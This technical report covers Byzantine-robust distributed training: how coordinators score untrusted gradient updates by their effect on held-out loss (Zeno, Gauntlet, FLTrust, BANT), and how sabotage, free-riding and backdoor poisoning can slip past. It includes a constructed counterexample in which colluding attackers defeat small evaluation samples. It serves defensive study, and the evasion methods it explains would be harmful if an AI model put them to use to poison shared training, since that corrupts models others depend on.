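# Scoring untrusted gradient updates by their effect on held-out loss: when it resists gaming and when it does not

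## Why a coordinator tests updates on its own data

Distributed training means training one machine-learning model on many computers at once. Usually a single company owns all the computers, but some projects train over the internet on other people's machines. A few of these projects are permissionless, meaning anyone can join without approval or an identity check. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes a permissionless run that produced a language model with 1.2 billion parameters. The organisers had no control over who registered or what hardware participants used, and they paid participants in crypto tokens according to the measured value of their contributions.

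The coordinator of such a project must decide which contributions go into the model and which deserve payment. One way is to apply a contribution to a copy of the model and measure whether the copy then predicts the coordinator's own data better than before. The case for this test rests largely on the problems with methods that need less computation and use only the contributions themselves.

### Workers, rounds and updates

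A neural network is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and training searches for values that keep its errors small. The loss is a single number that measures the size of those errors on a given set of examples. A language model has a high loss when it assigns low probability to the words that come next. The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry per parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Stochastic gradient descent, a widely used training method, estimates the gradient on a small random batch of examples, moves the parameters a short step in the opposite direction, and repeats.

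The most common way to spread training over many machines is data parallelism, which Bouhata, Moumen and colleagues (2022) explain in *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning*. Every worker holds a full copy of the model and a different part of the data. In each round, the coordinator sends out the current parameters, and each worker estimates the gradient on its share of the data and sends the estimate back. The coordinator then combines the estimates, normally by averaging, and takes one step. Each estimate is noisy because it rests on few examples, so extra workers help because averaging partly cancels their independent errors.

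Sending a gradient after every step is too slow over ordinary internet connections, so workers in such runs often take many steps alone before they report. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, document a permissionless run that trained a 72-billion-parameter model this way. Each worker $r$ copies the shared parameters $\theta$, takes 30 training steps on its own data and arrives at its own version, $\theta_r$. It then submits a compressed form of the difference,

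$$\Delta_r = \theta - \theta_r,$$

which goes by the name of pseudo-gradient. The next shared model is $\theta - \alpha\bar{\Delta}$, where $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average of the submitted differences and $\alpha$ a step size. With $\alpha = 1$, and leaving compression aside, this simply averages the workers' models. An update is whichever of the two vectors, gradient or pseudo-gradient, a worker submits.

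At that run's basic settings, one update condenses training on about 11.8 million tokens (pieces of words). The coordinator sees only the resulting vector. It could repeat the work to check it, but then it might as well have done the training itself. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) pointed out early on, in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, that repeating each computation on every machine defeats the purpose of distributing it.

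### One bad update in an average

Suppose a model has a single parameter, and each update is a proposed change to it. Four honest workers propose 0.7, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.0. If a fifth worker sends −100, the average becomes −19.2, so the model moves about 19 times as far as it should, in the wrong direction.

The fifth worker may be malicious or have a broken graphics card. Either way, it is called a Byzantine worker, a term from distributed computing for a participant that may send anything. Blanchard and colleagues proved that no weighted sum of the updates with fixed, non-zero weights tolerates even one such worker. A Byzantine worker can make the average of $n$ updates equal any vector $U$ by sending $nU$ minus the sum of the other updates. In the example, sending −19 brings the average to −3. The proof assumes that the attacker knows what the others sent. This is plausible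 because workers in Gauntlet, the scoring system behind both permissionless runs above, publish their updates to everyone on the network.

Limiting the size of updates removes the crudest version of the problem. In the Covenant run, Lidin and colleagues scaled updates relative to their median length so that no participant could dominate. If the coordinator scales all five updates in the example to the median length, 1.1, then −100 becomes −1.1 and the average is 0.66, so training slows down but still moves in the right direction. Scaling updates doesn't change their direction, so if three of the five workers were hostile, the average would again point backwards.

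### Comparing updates with one another

Many papers replace the average with a rule that gives outliers little or no influence. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, a 2018 paper, analysed two of the simplest such rules. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle submitted value for each parameter. The trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. For the values 0.7, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and −100, the median is 1.0 and the trimmed mean, with one value cut from each end, is 0.93, so either rule would work here.

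Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, works with whole vectors. If there are $n$ workers and at most $f$ of them are Byzantine, Krum scores each update by summing its squared distances to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours, and the coordinator uses the update with the lowest score. The score leaves out more distant vectors because two colluding workers could exploit a sum over all the others. One could send a vector so remote that it drags the overall average away, and the other could place its own vector near the displaced average, where the total squared distance is smallest. In the example, with $f = 1$, the update 1.1 scores 0.02 and is chosen, while −100 scores above 20,000.

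The proof that Krum works requires $2f + 2 < n$ and close agreement among honest updates. With 20 workers, 8 of them Byzantine, an honest update must typically differ from the true gradient by less than about 3.5% of the gradient's length. Larger batches reduce the noise, but only by the square root of the batch size, so a worker whose error is as large as the gradient itself would need a batch some 800 times bigger. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and practitioners get decent results outside them, mostly with MultiKrum, which averages several low-scoring updates instead of taking one. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust.

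The same paper shows precisely where every rule of this family stops. Its measure of robustness, $\kappa^*$, is a worst case over all possible sets of updates: the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average, divided by the variance of the honest updates. Whatever the rule,

$$\kappa^* \geq \frac{f}{n - 2f},$$

and no finite value is possible unless $n - 2f > 0$. With 100 workers the floor is 0.125 for 10 Byzantine workers, 2 for 40 and 24.5 for 49. At 50 it no longer exists. The reason is easy to see. Suppose half the updates sit in one place and half in another. Either half could be the honest one, and a rule that receives nothing except the updates has no grounds for preferring one to the other.

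So all these methods need an honest majority of registered identities. Where registration is free, one operator can register any number of identities (Sybil identities), and the coordinator has no basis for estimating $f$. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Zeno*, an early method that scores updates by their effect on the loss, object to the assumption even for ordinary failures, because nothing in practice limits the number of faulty machines. An honest majority is a reasonable assumption for twenty hospitals that have signed a contract, but there is little reason to expect one in an anonymous network that pays its participants.

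### What trusted data adds

Now suppose three of the five workers are hostile. The updates are 0.7, 1.2, −1.9, −2.0 and −2.1, and the median is −1.9. Comparing the updates with one another cannot show that the first two are the honest ones. But suppose the coordinator also has a few examples it trusts. The parameter is 2, the best value for the trusted examples is 5, and the loss is the squared distance from 5, so the loss before any update is 9. The two honest updates reduce it to 5.3 and 3.2, while each of the other three raises it to 24 or more. This test scores each update separately, so the result does not depend on how many workers are hostile.

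*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) gave this intuition a general theory. It considers a dataset in which only a fraction $\alpha$ of the points is real and an adversary may have chosen the rest. If $\alpha$ is one half, the fake points can be a shifted copy of the real ones, and nobody can tell which group is real. The paper showed that the damage often goes no further than this ambiguity, because fake points close to the real ones can bias the answer only a little and fake points far from them form a visible cluster of their own. Even when real data are a small minority, an algorithm can therefore do list-decodable learning, which means returning a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is accurate.

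Choosing from the list requires outside information, but only a little. Charikar and colleagues use the term semi-verified learning for combining a large untrusted dataset with a few verified points. Picking the right answer out of $m$ candidates takes on the order of $\log m$ verified points, so going from ten candidates to a thousand only triples the requirement. A coordinator that tests updates on its own data does much the same thing. Each update yields a candidate model, and the coordinator uses its trusted examples to choose among the candidates. As Charikar and colleagues also note, this works only if a non-negligible fraction of the untrusted data is good.

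An obvious objection is that a coordinator with trusted data could just train on them. Zhao and Wan (2023) make this objection mathematically in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*. For several methods that rely on a clean dataset, including Zeno, the guaranteed error shrinks only as $\sqrt{d/N_A}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $N_A$ the number of clean examples. This is hardly better than learning from the clean data alone, and for a model with billions of parameters the guarantee is very weak. Zhao and Wan's own method does better by using the workers' updates in directions where they are consistent and the clean data only in the rest. How best to combine the two sources is unsettled. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier algorithms produced lists of low accuracy, and that semi-verified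 learners built on them inherited the error. The objection concerns worst-case theory, though, and a method with a weak guarantee may still perform well in practice.

The test also requires the coordinator to keep its clean data secret. Zhao and Wan show that an adversary who knows the clean data can make its updates mirror the honest ones around the clean data's average. Both groups are then equally far from that average, so the coordinator again cannot tell which group is honest.

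### Reject on negative impact

The practical idea came from spam filtering and predates the theory. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, studied SpamBayes, a filter that learns from its users' mail which words indicate spam. Their "dictionary attack" uses messages filled with ordinary words. After training on these messages as spam, the filter counts those words as signs of spam and starts blocking legitimate mail. When attack messages made up 1% of a 10,000-message training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate messages.

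The main defence, reject on negative impact, tests every message before the filter trains on it. It draws 20 training messages and 50 validation messages from an existing pool of mail, trains one filter on the 20 and another on the 20 plus the message under test, and counts how many more validation messages the second filter gets wrong. It repeats this for five random draws, averages the results, and discards the message if it clearly did harm.

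On 120 ordinary spam messages and 15 repetitions of each of seven dictionary attacks, the test caught every attack message and raised no false alarm. Each attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter recognised correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while the worst ordinary spam message reduced it by 4.4. The two groups did not overlap, but the gap between them was not wide. Even ordinary spam could do visible damage, presumably because one addition to a training set of 20 weighs heavily. Nelson and colleagues called the experiment preliminary.

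Reject on negative impact failed against focused attacks, in which the attacker tries to make the filter block a particular future email, such as a competitor's bid, by sending spam that contains words the email is likely to use. An attacker who guessed 30% of the target email's words changed its classification in 60% of cases. The test could not separate the attack messages from ordinary spam because the validation messages contained nothing like the target, so the test did not detect the harm. Any test of this design has that limit, since it measures damage only on the examples the coordinator holds.

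Eleven years later, *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) applied the idea to model updates instead of training messages. In federated learning, participants train a shared model while each keeps its own data. In the paper's defense, the coordinator measures how each worker's submission affects the shared model's error rate or loss on a validation set, and removes the submissions with the worst effect before combining the rest.

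### What an adversary may want

Whether a loss test is good enough depends on the adversary's goal. The classic goal in the Byzantine literature is sabotage. Bouhata and colleagues describe attackers who prevent training from converging or force it towards values they choose. An update that wrecks the model raises the loss, so the test works best against sabotage, at least when the damage shows in a single update.

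Free-riders want the model to succeed, but they want the reward, which may be money or the finished model, without doing the work. *Free-riders in Federated Learning* (2019) gives two motives: a participant may have no suitable data, or may not wish to expose what it has. *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi, 2020) describes the simplest version, in which the free-rider returns the parameters it received unchanged. More careful free-riders add noise as a disguise. Fraboni and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, training still converges to the honest participants' model, so the harm falls mainly on whoever pays. In permissionless networks, a worker can also copy someone else's update and submit it as its own. The copy lowers the loss exactly as much as the original, so a test of usefulness cannot show whether the worker did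 the work.

Other participants do real work but try to get paid for more than they did. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) describes participants who train on a small dataset and pass it off as a large one to collect a bigger reward, without intending to harm the model. A coordinator that pays by score has to accept that people will optimise for the score, and gaming can be hard to distinguish from legitimate effort. Gauntlet's designers want workers to depart from the standard recipe if they can improve on it, for instance by processing more data per round. Lidin and colleagues expect some workers to send faulty updates while trying in good faith to earn more.

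The last aim is to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. *Federated Learning* (2022), a survey, lists rejection by loss as a defence against poisoned models and counts backdoored models among them. The spam experiments are a reason to doubt that this defence works against backdoors. A backdoored model can perform as well as before on ordinary text, so if the trigger never occurs in the coordinator's data, the loss on that data may not change at all.

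## How the loss score is computed and what it measures

The spam filter's defence had to train a second filter to test a message. A coordinator that receives updates can skip this retraining because the worker has already done it. Systems that score updates this way differ mainly in how far they move the copy of the model along the update and in how they treat the update's length.

### Two formulas

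In Zeno, the coordinator gives an update $u$ the score

$$f(x) - f(x - \gamma u) - \rho\|u\|^2.$$

Here $x$ is the current parameters and $f$ is the average loss on a small random sample that the coordinator draws. The learning rate $\gamma$ sets how far the model moves along an update, so $f(x - \gamma u)$ is the loss after the proposed step. The length of the update is $\|u\|$, and the constant $\rho$ sets the size of the penalty for long updates. Xie and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.1$, $\rho = 0.0005$ and samples of four images in their experiments.

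Informally, the length penalty makes sense because a small faulty update does little harm and honest updates cancel it easily. The proof behind Zeno gives a more exact reason. The coordinator scores updates one at a time but applies an average of several. If the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, averaging several candidate models gives a loss no higher than the average of their losses, and $\rho$ can be zero. The loss of a neural network isn't convex, so the average of two good models can be bad. If the loss curves downward by at most $c$ in any direction, setting $\rho$ to $c\gamma^2/2$ is enough to make up for the extra loss that averaging can cause. The experimental settings therefore allow for downward curvature of up to $c = 0.1$. A large $\rho$ would be safer in theory, but it makes the score less sensitive to the fall in loss, so Xie and colleagues recommend a small one.

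Gauntlet leaves the penalty out. Lidin and colleagues define its LossScore as

$$L(\theta, D) - L(\theta - \beta\Delta, D),$$

where $\theta$ is the shared model's parameters, $\Delta$ the worker's pseudo-gradient, $D$ a random subset of the training data and $L$ the average loss on it. The scaling factor $\beta$ is the test step, the distance that the coordinator moves the copy along the update. With $\beta = 1$ and no compression, $\theta - \Delta$ is simply the worker's own model after local training, so the score is the difference in loss between the shared model and the worker's. Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2025), in *Trial and Trust*, use the same difference without a penalty in a method called BANT, and set the test step equal to the learning rate.

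### Alignment minus curvature

A second-order Taylor expansion shows what the difference in loss measures. Let $g$ be the gradient on the evaluation data and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. Then

$$L(\theta) - L(\theta - \beta\Delta) \approx \beta\, g^\top\Delta - \tfrac{1}{2}\beta^2\,\Delta^\top H \Delta.$$

The product $g^\top\Delta$ is the update's alignment with the evaluation gradient. It is positive when the angle between the two vectors is less than 90 degrees. The term with $H$ is a curvature penalty, which arises because the loss usually falls more slowly further along the update and may start to rise. Doubling the length of an update doubles the alignment but quadruples the curvature penalty.

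For a model with one parameter $x$, loss $\tfrac{1}{2}x^2$ and starting point $x = 1$, the gradient and the curvature both equal 1. With a test step of 0.1, an update $u$ scores exactly $0.1u - 0.005u^2$. The correct update, $u = 1$, scores 0.095, and its opposite, $u = -1$, scores −0.105. The update $u = 30$ has the correct sign but scores −1.5, because it moves the model past the minimum to $x = -2$. The score peaks at 0.5 for $u = 10$, which moves the model to the minimum, and turns negative beyond $u = 20$.

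With many parameters, an update of pure noise has no alignment with the true gradient on average, but where the loss curves upward, the curvature still lowers the update's score, so the score tends to be negative. The same effect lowers honest workers' scores, since each of their updates mixes the true gradient with noise. Molodtsov and colleagues note that an honest gradient can raise the loss, so BANT carries over part of each worker's earlier weight instead of relying on one round's score.

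The newest version of the idea puts the curvature cost into the formula directly. Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov (2026), in *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*, propose Grad-BANT, whose score is

$$\langle \nabla f_0(x), u\rangle - \frac{L\gamma}{2}\|u\|^2.$$

The angle brackets denote the same product as $g^\top\Delta$, and $f_0$ is the loss on the coordinator's trusted data. $L$ is now the smoothness constant, an upper limit on how fast the gradient of $f_0$ can change. Since the true curvature never exceeds $L$, a positive score guarantees that applying the update alone at step $\gamma$ lowers $f_0$. The test is conservative because the curvature along most directions may be far below $L$, in which case the formula rejects long updates that would have helped. For a neural network, the coordinator must also choose $L$ without knowing its true value.

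### The test step and the applied step

Lidin and colleagues recommend a test step $\beta$ smaller than the model's learning rate $\alpha$. They set $\beta$ to a fixed fraction of $\alpha$ because a single worker's update is noisier than the average of many. They found that large test steps produced negative scores more often and made the ranking of workers inconsistent.

This follows from the expansion. Suppose the curvature is 1 in every direction, the true gradient has length 1, and an honest update adds noise with a squared length of 29. Its alignment is 1 and its $\Delta^\top H\Delta$ is 30. At a step of 0.1 the score is 0.1 − 0.15 = −0.05, so the update looks harmful. But the average of 15 such updates, with independent noise, would lower the loss by about 0.085 at the same step, because averaging removes most of the noise. At a test step of 0.05 the single update scores 0.0125, which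 at least has the right sign.

The paper is inconsistent about the size of this step. Its text defines the score using $\beta$, which it says should be smaller than the learning rate $\alpha$, but its Algorithm 1 moves the copy by $\alpha$ and lists $\beta$ as a decay constant for a running average. The paper doesn't make clear which step size the live run used.

The choice of test step matters because an update that lowers the loss at a small step can raise it at full size. In the one-parameter example, $u = 5$ scores 0.375 at a test step of 0.1. If the coordinator applies it at a step of 1, the parameter jumps from 1 to −4 and the loss rises from 0.5 to 8. The update with the best score, $u = 10$, would raise the loss to 40.5. For a convex loss, an update that helps at the test step also helps at any shorter step, but it may raise the loss at a longer one.

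Averaging reduces the problem as long as few workers send longer updates. If 14 workers send 1 and one sends 5, the average is 1.27 and the loss after a full step is only 0.04. But every worker whose pay depends on the score has a reason to send longer updates, and averaging doesn't help when they all do.

### Normalising updates

The coordinator can close the gap by scaling every update to a standard length before both the test and the real step. If the standard length in the example is 1, then $u = 5$ becomes 1, scores 0.095 and, at a step of 1, moves the model exactly to the minimum. Submitting a longer update then does not raise the score. This works because 1 is a suitable length for the applied step; with a standard length of 5, the loss would still rise to 8.

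The standard length therefore has to come from a reliable source. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) has the coordinator train on a small trusted dataset as if it were a worker, then scale every submitted update to the length of the coordinator's own update. The median length, which Lidin and colleagues used in the Covenant run, needs no extra training, but it is a safe standard only if most submissions have a reasonable length. Someone who registers enough identities could move the median, so using it brings back part of the honest-majority assumption that the loss score was supposed to remove.

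In the earlier run with 1.2 billion parameters, Lidin and colleagues scaled each compressed update to length 1 before averaging, then replaced each entry of the average with its sign, +1 or −1. Every parameter with a non-zero entry therefore moved by exactly $\alpha$ in each round. In simulations where all workers cooperated, scaling to length 1 did not affect convergence.

For consistency, the coordinator in that run also took the sign of each entry when it tested a single update. This fixes the size of the test step but discards the relative sizes of the entries. Suppose the evaluation gradient is (1, 0.6, 0.6) and a worker sends (1, −0.1, −0.1). The alignment is 0.88, so the update is useful despite two small errors. Taking signs turns the update into (1, −1, −1), and the alignment falls to −0.2. The coordinator averages the original update, in which the errors are still small, so a poor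 score doesn't necessarily mean that the update would have done harm.

### How many examples a score needs

A score is estimated from a sample of examples, and one update often reduces the loss by much less than the loss varies from example to example. The coordinator can remove most of that variation by measuring the loss before and after the update on the same examples. A hard example has a high loss under either model, so its difficulty cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other.

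Let $d$ be the update's true average gain per example and $s$ the standard deviation of the gain from one example to the next. The average over $n$ independent examples has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{n}$. For the true gain to be $z$ standard errors above zero, the coordinator needs about

$$n \approx \left(\frac{zs}{d}\right)^2$$

examples. With a mean gain of 0.001, a spread of 0.05 and $z = 2$, that makes 10,000, and the score will still have the wrong sign about 2% of the time. If the coordinator measured the two losses on separate samples, and the loss itself varied with a standard deviation of 1, it would need about 8 million examples in each.

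If each of the ten thousand examples is a text of 2,048 tokens, the length used in the Covenant run, the coordinator has to process about 20 million tokens to score one update that came from training on 11.8 million. Computing a loss takes roughly a third of the work of training on the same text, so scoring the update would take more than half as much work as producing it. These numbers are illustrative, but coordinators settle for small, noisy samples because large ones take so much computation. Ranking two honest workers is even harder, because $d$ is then the difference between their gains.

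Sabotage is much easier to detect. Xie and colleagues tested Zeno on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, with 20 workers, 8 of which trained on systematically wrong labels. Larger samples helped a little, but training succeeded even when the coordinator scored updates on a single image per round. Under the formula, a score from four images with $z = 2$ is reliable only for effects at least as large as the spread, so it can expose gross faults but can't measure small differences in quality.

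Xie and colleagues also argued that one example is enough in theory, since the convergence rate they derived doesn't depend on how noisy the score is. Molodtsov and colleagues found an error in that proof. The coordinator uses the sample to choose which updates to apply, so the new model depends on the sample, and its loss on that sample is no longer an unbiased estimate of its true loss. An update can score well partly because it happens to suit the examples drawn, and the proof doesn't account for this. Molodtsov and colleagues' own analysis of BANT uses a fixed set of $N$ examples and includes an explicit error term of order $1/N$, up to logarithmic factors, which further rounds of training don't remove.

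Lidin and colleagues saw this noise in a simulation they ran for Gauntlet. One worker trained on 400,000 tokens per round, another on 800,000, and a third had fallen three rounds behind the shared model. Their scores jumped from round to round, but their relative performance stayed consistent. The worker that used more data came first and the delayed one came last. Gauntlet therefore builds long-run ratings from the order of the scores within each round.

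### What the test costs

Computing the loss on one example takes one forward pass, a single run of the example through the network. If the coordinator uses the same $n$ examples for every worker, it computes the unchanged model's loss on them only once, so scoring $m$ updates takes $(m + 1)n$ forward passes. The Zeno experiments used 20 workers and 4 examples, which required 21 × 4 = 84 passes. Xie and colleagues compare this with the 190 pairwise distances that Krum needs for 20 workers, treating a forward pass and a distance as roughly equal work. Each worker computed gradients on 100 images, so the coordinator did less work than a single worker.

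That comparison depends on a sample of four. With large language models and bigger samples, the test quickly becomes the bottleneck. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the coordinator could score only 5 workers per round but averaged updates from 15. At least 10 of the 15 updates in every average therefore had no loss score from that round, and the coordinator accepted them based on the workers' earlier results and some checks that need little compute.

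### Cheaper stand-ins

The coordinator can avoid a separate forward pass for each update by computing the evaluation gradient once and comparing every update with it. Xie and colleagues did this in Zeno++, a version of Zeno for asynchronous training, in which the coordinator handles each update as it arrives. The score keeps only the alignment part of the expansion, along with the length penalty:

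$$\gamma\,\langle v, u\rangle - \rho\|u\|^2, \qquad v = \nabla f(x).$$

If the score leaves out the measured effect of curvature, an overlong update can again score well while raising the loss. In the one-parameter example, $u = 30$ scores 3 before the penalty, although it would raise the loss by 1.5. With the $\rho$ of 0.002 that Xie and colleagues used, the score is still 1.2. Zeno++ avoids this by first scaling every update to the length of $v$. The score then equals $\|v\|^2(\gamma\cos\varphi - \rho)$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the update and the evaluation gradient, so for a given $v$ only the direction of an update affects its score.

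To save more work, the coordinator recomputed $v$ only once every ten steps, on 128 images, an average of 12.8 gradients per step. Xie and colleagues didn't run the version with the full loss difference because it required too much computation. Zeno++ filtered out most harmful gradients, but also about half of the honest ones. It still produced a much better model than training only on the coordinator's 2,500 validation images, which is some practical evidence against the objection that a coordinator with trusted data could just train on that data alone.

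FLTrust uses the angle to set each update's weight. If $g_0$ is the update that the coordinator computed from its trusted data, the worker's update $g_i$ gets the trust score

$$TS_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\langle g_i, g_0\rangle}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_0\|}\right),$$

which is the cosine of the angle between the two, with negative values set to zero. The coordinator scales every update to the length of $g_0$ and takes an average weighted by these scores. Suppose $g_0$ is (1, 0) and three workers send (3, 4), (0.08, −0.06) and (−30, 40). The cosines are 0.6, 0.8 and −0.6, so the large third update gets no weight. The other two become (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), and their weighted average is (0.71, 0).

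Scaling has made the tiny second update ten times as large. Cao and colleagues do this deliberately because they think small updates are more likely to come from honest workers. They report that about 100 trusted examples are enough, as long as these don't differ too much from the overall training data. Besides obtaining these examples, the coordinator only has to run a round of training on them and compute one cosine per worker.

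Compression can distort scores that depend on the angles between gradients. Shestakov and colleagues tested this with Grad-BANT on CIFAR-10 while 60% of the workers trained on wrong labels. The best accuracy was 55% when workers sent a random tenth of their gradient's entries, and 84% when they sent the same amount of data as random mixtures of all the entries, which approximately preserves lengths and angles. A measured loss difference avoids this problem because the coordinator applies the decompressed update and observes the result.

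Shestakov and colleagues also compared the methods, using ten workers and a larger network than the Zeno experiments used. The table gives the best test accuracy; guessing would achieve 10%.

| Method | No attack | 60% of workers train on wrong labels | 40% of workers send random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeno | 92% | 36% | 11% |
| FLTrust | 77% | 70% | 10% |
| Grad-BANT, compressed by half | 91% | 86% | 62% |

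These figures are hard to reconcile with the original papers. Xie and colleagues reported that Zeno copes when 12 of 20 workers train on wrong labels, which is the same attack at the same proportion and on the same images. Cao and colleagues reported that FLTrust with 60% malicious workers was as accurate on handwritten digits as plain averaging without an attack. Shestakov and colleagues were comparing their own method with older ones, and they used different networks and settings from the original papers. The expansion implies that large random vectors get poor loss scores, so Zeno's collapse in the last column probably comes more from settings, such as the sample size or the number of updates kept, than from the formula.

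## From scores to acceptance: rankings, thresholds and their guarantees

After scoring the updates, the coordinator decides which ones to apply to the model and how much weight to give each. It can keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring updates, accept every update above a cut-off, weight updates by their scores, or judge workers by their results over many rounds. The main theorem about keeping the highest-scoring updates has a flawed proof, and a counterexample shows that the theorem is false when the evaluation sample is small.

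### Keeping the best scores

In Zeno, $m$ workers send updates and $q$ of them are faulty. The coordinator discards the $b$ updates with the lowest scores and averages the other $m - b$. This doesn't require identifying the faulty workers, who may change from round to round. Its guarantee holds with as few as one honest worker, provided that $b$ is at least $q$.

Xie and colleagues start from the fact that the $i$-th best submission overall scores at least as well as the $i$-th best honest submission, because adding submissions can't lower the $i$-th best score. Suppose three honest updates score 5, 3 and 1, and two faulty ones score 4 and 2. With $b = 2$, the coordinator keeps the updates scoring 5, 4 and 3, which match or beat the honest scores of 5, 3 and 1 at each rank. If both faulty updates had scored −100, it would have kept exactly the three honest ones. A faulty update therefore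 gets in only by outscoring an honest one. If $b$ were smaller than $q$, the coordinator would keep more updates than there are honest ones, so the lowest-ranked updates it kept would have no honest counterpart to be compared with.

However, the coordinator applies the average of the kept updates, not each one alone. For a convex loss, the average lowers the evaluation loss by at least the mean of the individual scores. For other losses, the reduction can be smaller than that mean, and Zeno's length penalty compensates for the shortfall.

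Theorem 1 of the paper turns this into a bound on the true loss $F$ after one round. If $\bar u$ is the average of the kept updates, then

$$\mathbb{E}[F(x-\gamma\bar u)] - F(x) \le -\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\nabla F(x)\|^2 + \gamma\,\frac{(b-q+1)(m-q)}{(m-b)^2}\,V + \frac{(L+c)\gamma^2}{2}\,G.$$

The negative term is the progress that training would make with exact gradients. $V$ limits the variance of an honest gradient, $G$ limits its expected squared length, and $c$ is the downward curvature for which the length penalty allows. The theorem assumes that

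- the evaluation loss equals the true loss on average over possible samples;
- the loss on every example is smooth, with a gradient that changes at a rate of at most $L$, and curves downward by no more than $c$;
- honest gradients are correct on average, with the limits $V$ and $G$;
- the learning rate $\gamma$ is at most $1/L$.

The coordinator also draws its sample after the updates have arrived, so faulty workers cannot fit their updates to it.

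The factor in front of $V$ shows how much a wrong guess about $q$ weakens the guarantee. With 20 workers, 12 of them faulty, and $b = 12$, the factor is $1 \times 8 / 8^2 = 0.125$, the same noise as in a plain average of the eight honest workers. With $b = 16$ it is $5 \times 8 / 4^2 = 2.5$, twenty times as large, so discarding too many updates loses much of the guarantee. Averaging four honest gradients picked at random would give only 0.25, but the bound must also hold when the ranking happens to pick the four worst. There is no guarantee at all if the coordinator discards too few updates, with $b$ smaller than $q$.

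The bound that Xie and colleagues prove for Zeno is weaker than their conclusion that it can converge as fast as training without faults. When they sum the bound over many rounds with suitably small steps, its noise term stays constant however long training runs. At $b = q = 12$ the average squared gradient may remain at $V/4$, whereas in ordinary stochastic gradient descent shrinking the steps would remove the noise.

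A separate result covers workers that hold different parts of the data. It bounds the average squared gradient by a sum that includes $4bG/m$. The squared gradient can't exceed $G$, so the bound gives no information once $b$ reaches a quarter of $m$, which includes the cases that matter.

### Why one evaluation example is not enough

The bound does not depend on the size of the evaluation sample, so Xie and colleagues thought a single example would be enough. The error that Molodtsov and colleagues found is in the step from the loss on the sample to the true loss. There the proof averages over all samples the coordinator might have drawn while holding the chosen updates fixed, although a different sample would have led to a different choice. This error does not by itself show that the bound is false.

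A small counterexample, constructed for this report, shows that this conclusion is false. Let the model have one parameter $x$, and let each example $z$ be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The loss on an example is $f(x;z) = \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 - zx$, so the true loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}x^2$. The model starts at its best value, $x = 0$, and the learning rate is 0.1. One of the three workers is honest, computes its gradient from one example, and sends +1 or −1. The other two are attackers, one of which always sends +10 and the other −10. The coordinator draws one evaluation example and keeps only the update with the best score, so $m = 3$ and $b = q = 2$.

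Whichever example the coordinator draws, one attacker's update fits it perfectly. That update scores 0.5, the other attacker's scores −1.5, and the honest update scores at most 0.095. The coordinator therefore always picks an attacker's update, which moves the model to +1 or −1 and raises the true loss from 0 to 0.5.

All the theorem's assumptions hold. The gradient at the starting point is zero, $V$, $G$ and $L$ equal 1, and the loss is convex, so $c$ and the length penalty can be zero. The theorem then limits the average rise to $0.1 + 0.005 = 0.105$. Adding the penalty from Zeno's experiments would lower the winning score only to 0.45. Between them, the attackers had covered both possibilities, so they did not need to predict the sample.

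The harm falls quickly as the coordinator averages the loss over more evaluation examples. The table shows this for the same example, with the same attackers.

| Evaluation examples | Rounds an attacker wins | Average rise in true loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 38% | 0.19 |
| 10 | 11% | 0.06 |
| 25 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 100 | almost none | 0.005 |

The last figure comes only from the honest worker's own noise. Attackers could adapt by sending shorter updates, but with 100 examples, updates of +3 and −3 would raise the loss by only a little over 0.01 on average. Four examples, the number used in most of Zeno's experiments, still exceed the theorem's limit.

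The example is a deliberately hard case. The true gradient is zero, so only noise separates the candidates, and the coordinator keeps just one. Early in training, when good updates lower the loss on almost any example, a tiny sample can work well. The danger is greatest near the end of training, when the remaining gains are small compared with the differences between examples.

No repaired version of the theorem seems to exist for Zeno itself, and the analysis by Molodtsov and colleagues covers only their own methods.

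### Zeno's experiments

Xie and colleagues tested Zeno on the CIFAR-10 images with 20 workers, 8 or 12 of them faulty, and compared it with the plain average, the median and Krum. They repeated each experiment ten times.

In one set of tests, the faulty workers replaced each label, a number from 0 to 9, with 9 minus that number. With 8 faulty workers, Zeno did about as well as Krum, and with 12 it did much better than all three alternatives. In another set, the faulty workers all sent the same vector, the negative of a gradient. With 12 faulty workers, only Zeno avoided complete failure. With 8, even the plain average did well, so that result is weak evidence for any defence. The average worked because reversed gradients have normal length and the honest majority cancelled them.

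When each worker held a different part of the data, wrong labels were harder to detect. Zeno learned more slowly but made reasonable progress, while the alternatives, Krum especially, did much worse. The theory gives no useful bound for this case, so the experiment is the only support for Zeno here.

These were important results in 2019, when most defences assumed an honest majority. But the experiments simulate broken machines and mislabelled data more than deliberate attacks. None of the faulty workers was designed to exploit the small evaluation sample, so the experiments could succeed with one image per round even if one image is unsafe.

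### Rejection under attacks designed for the rule

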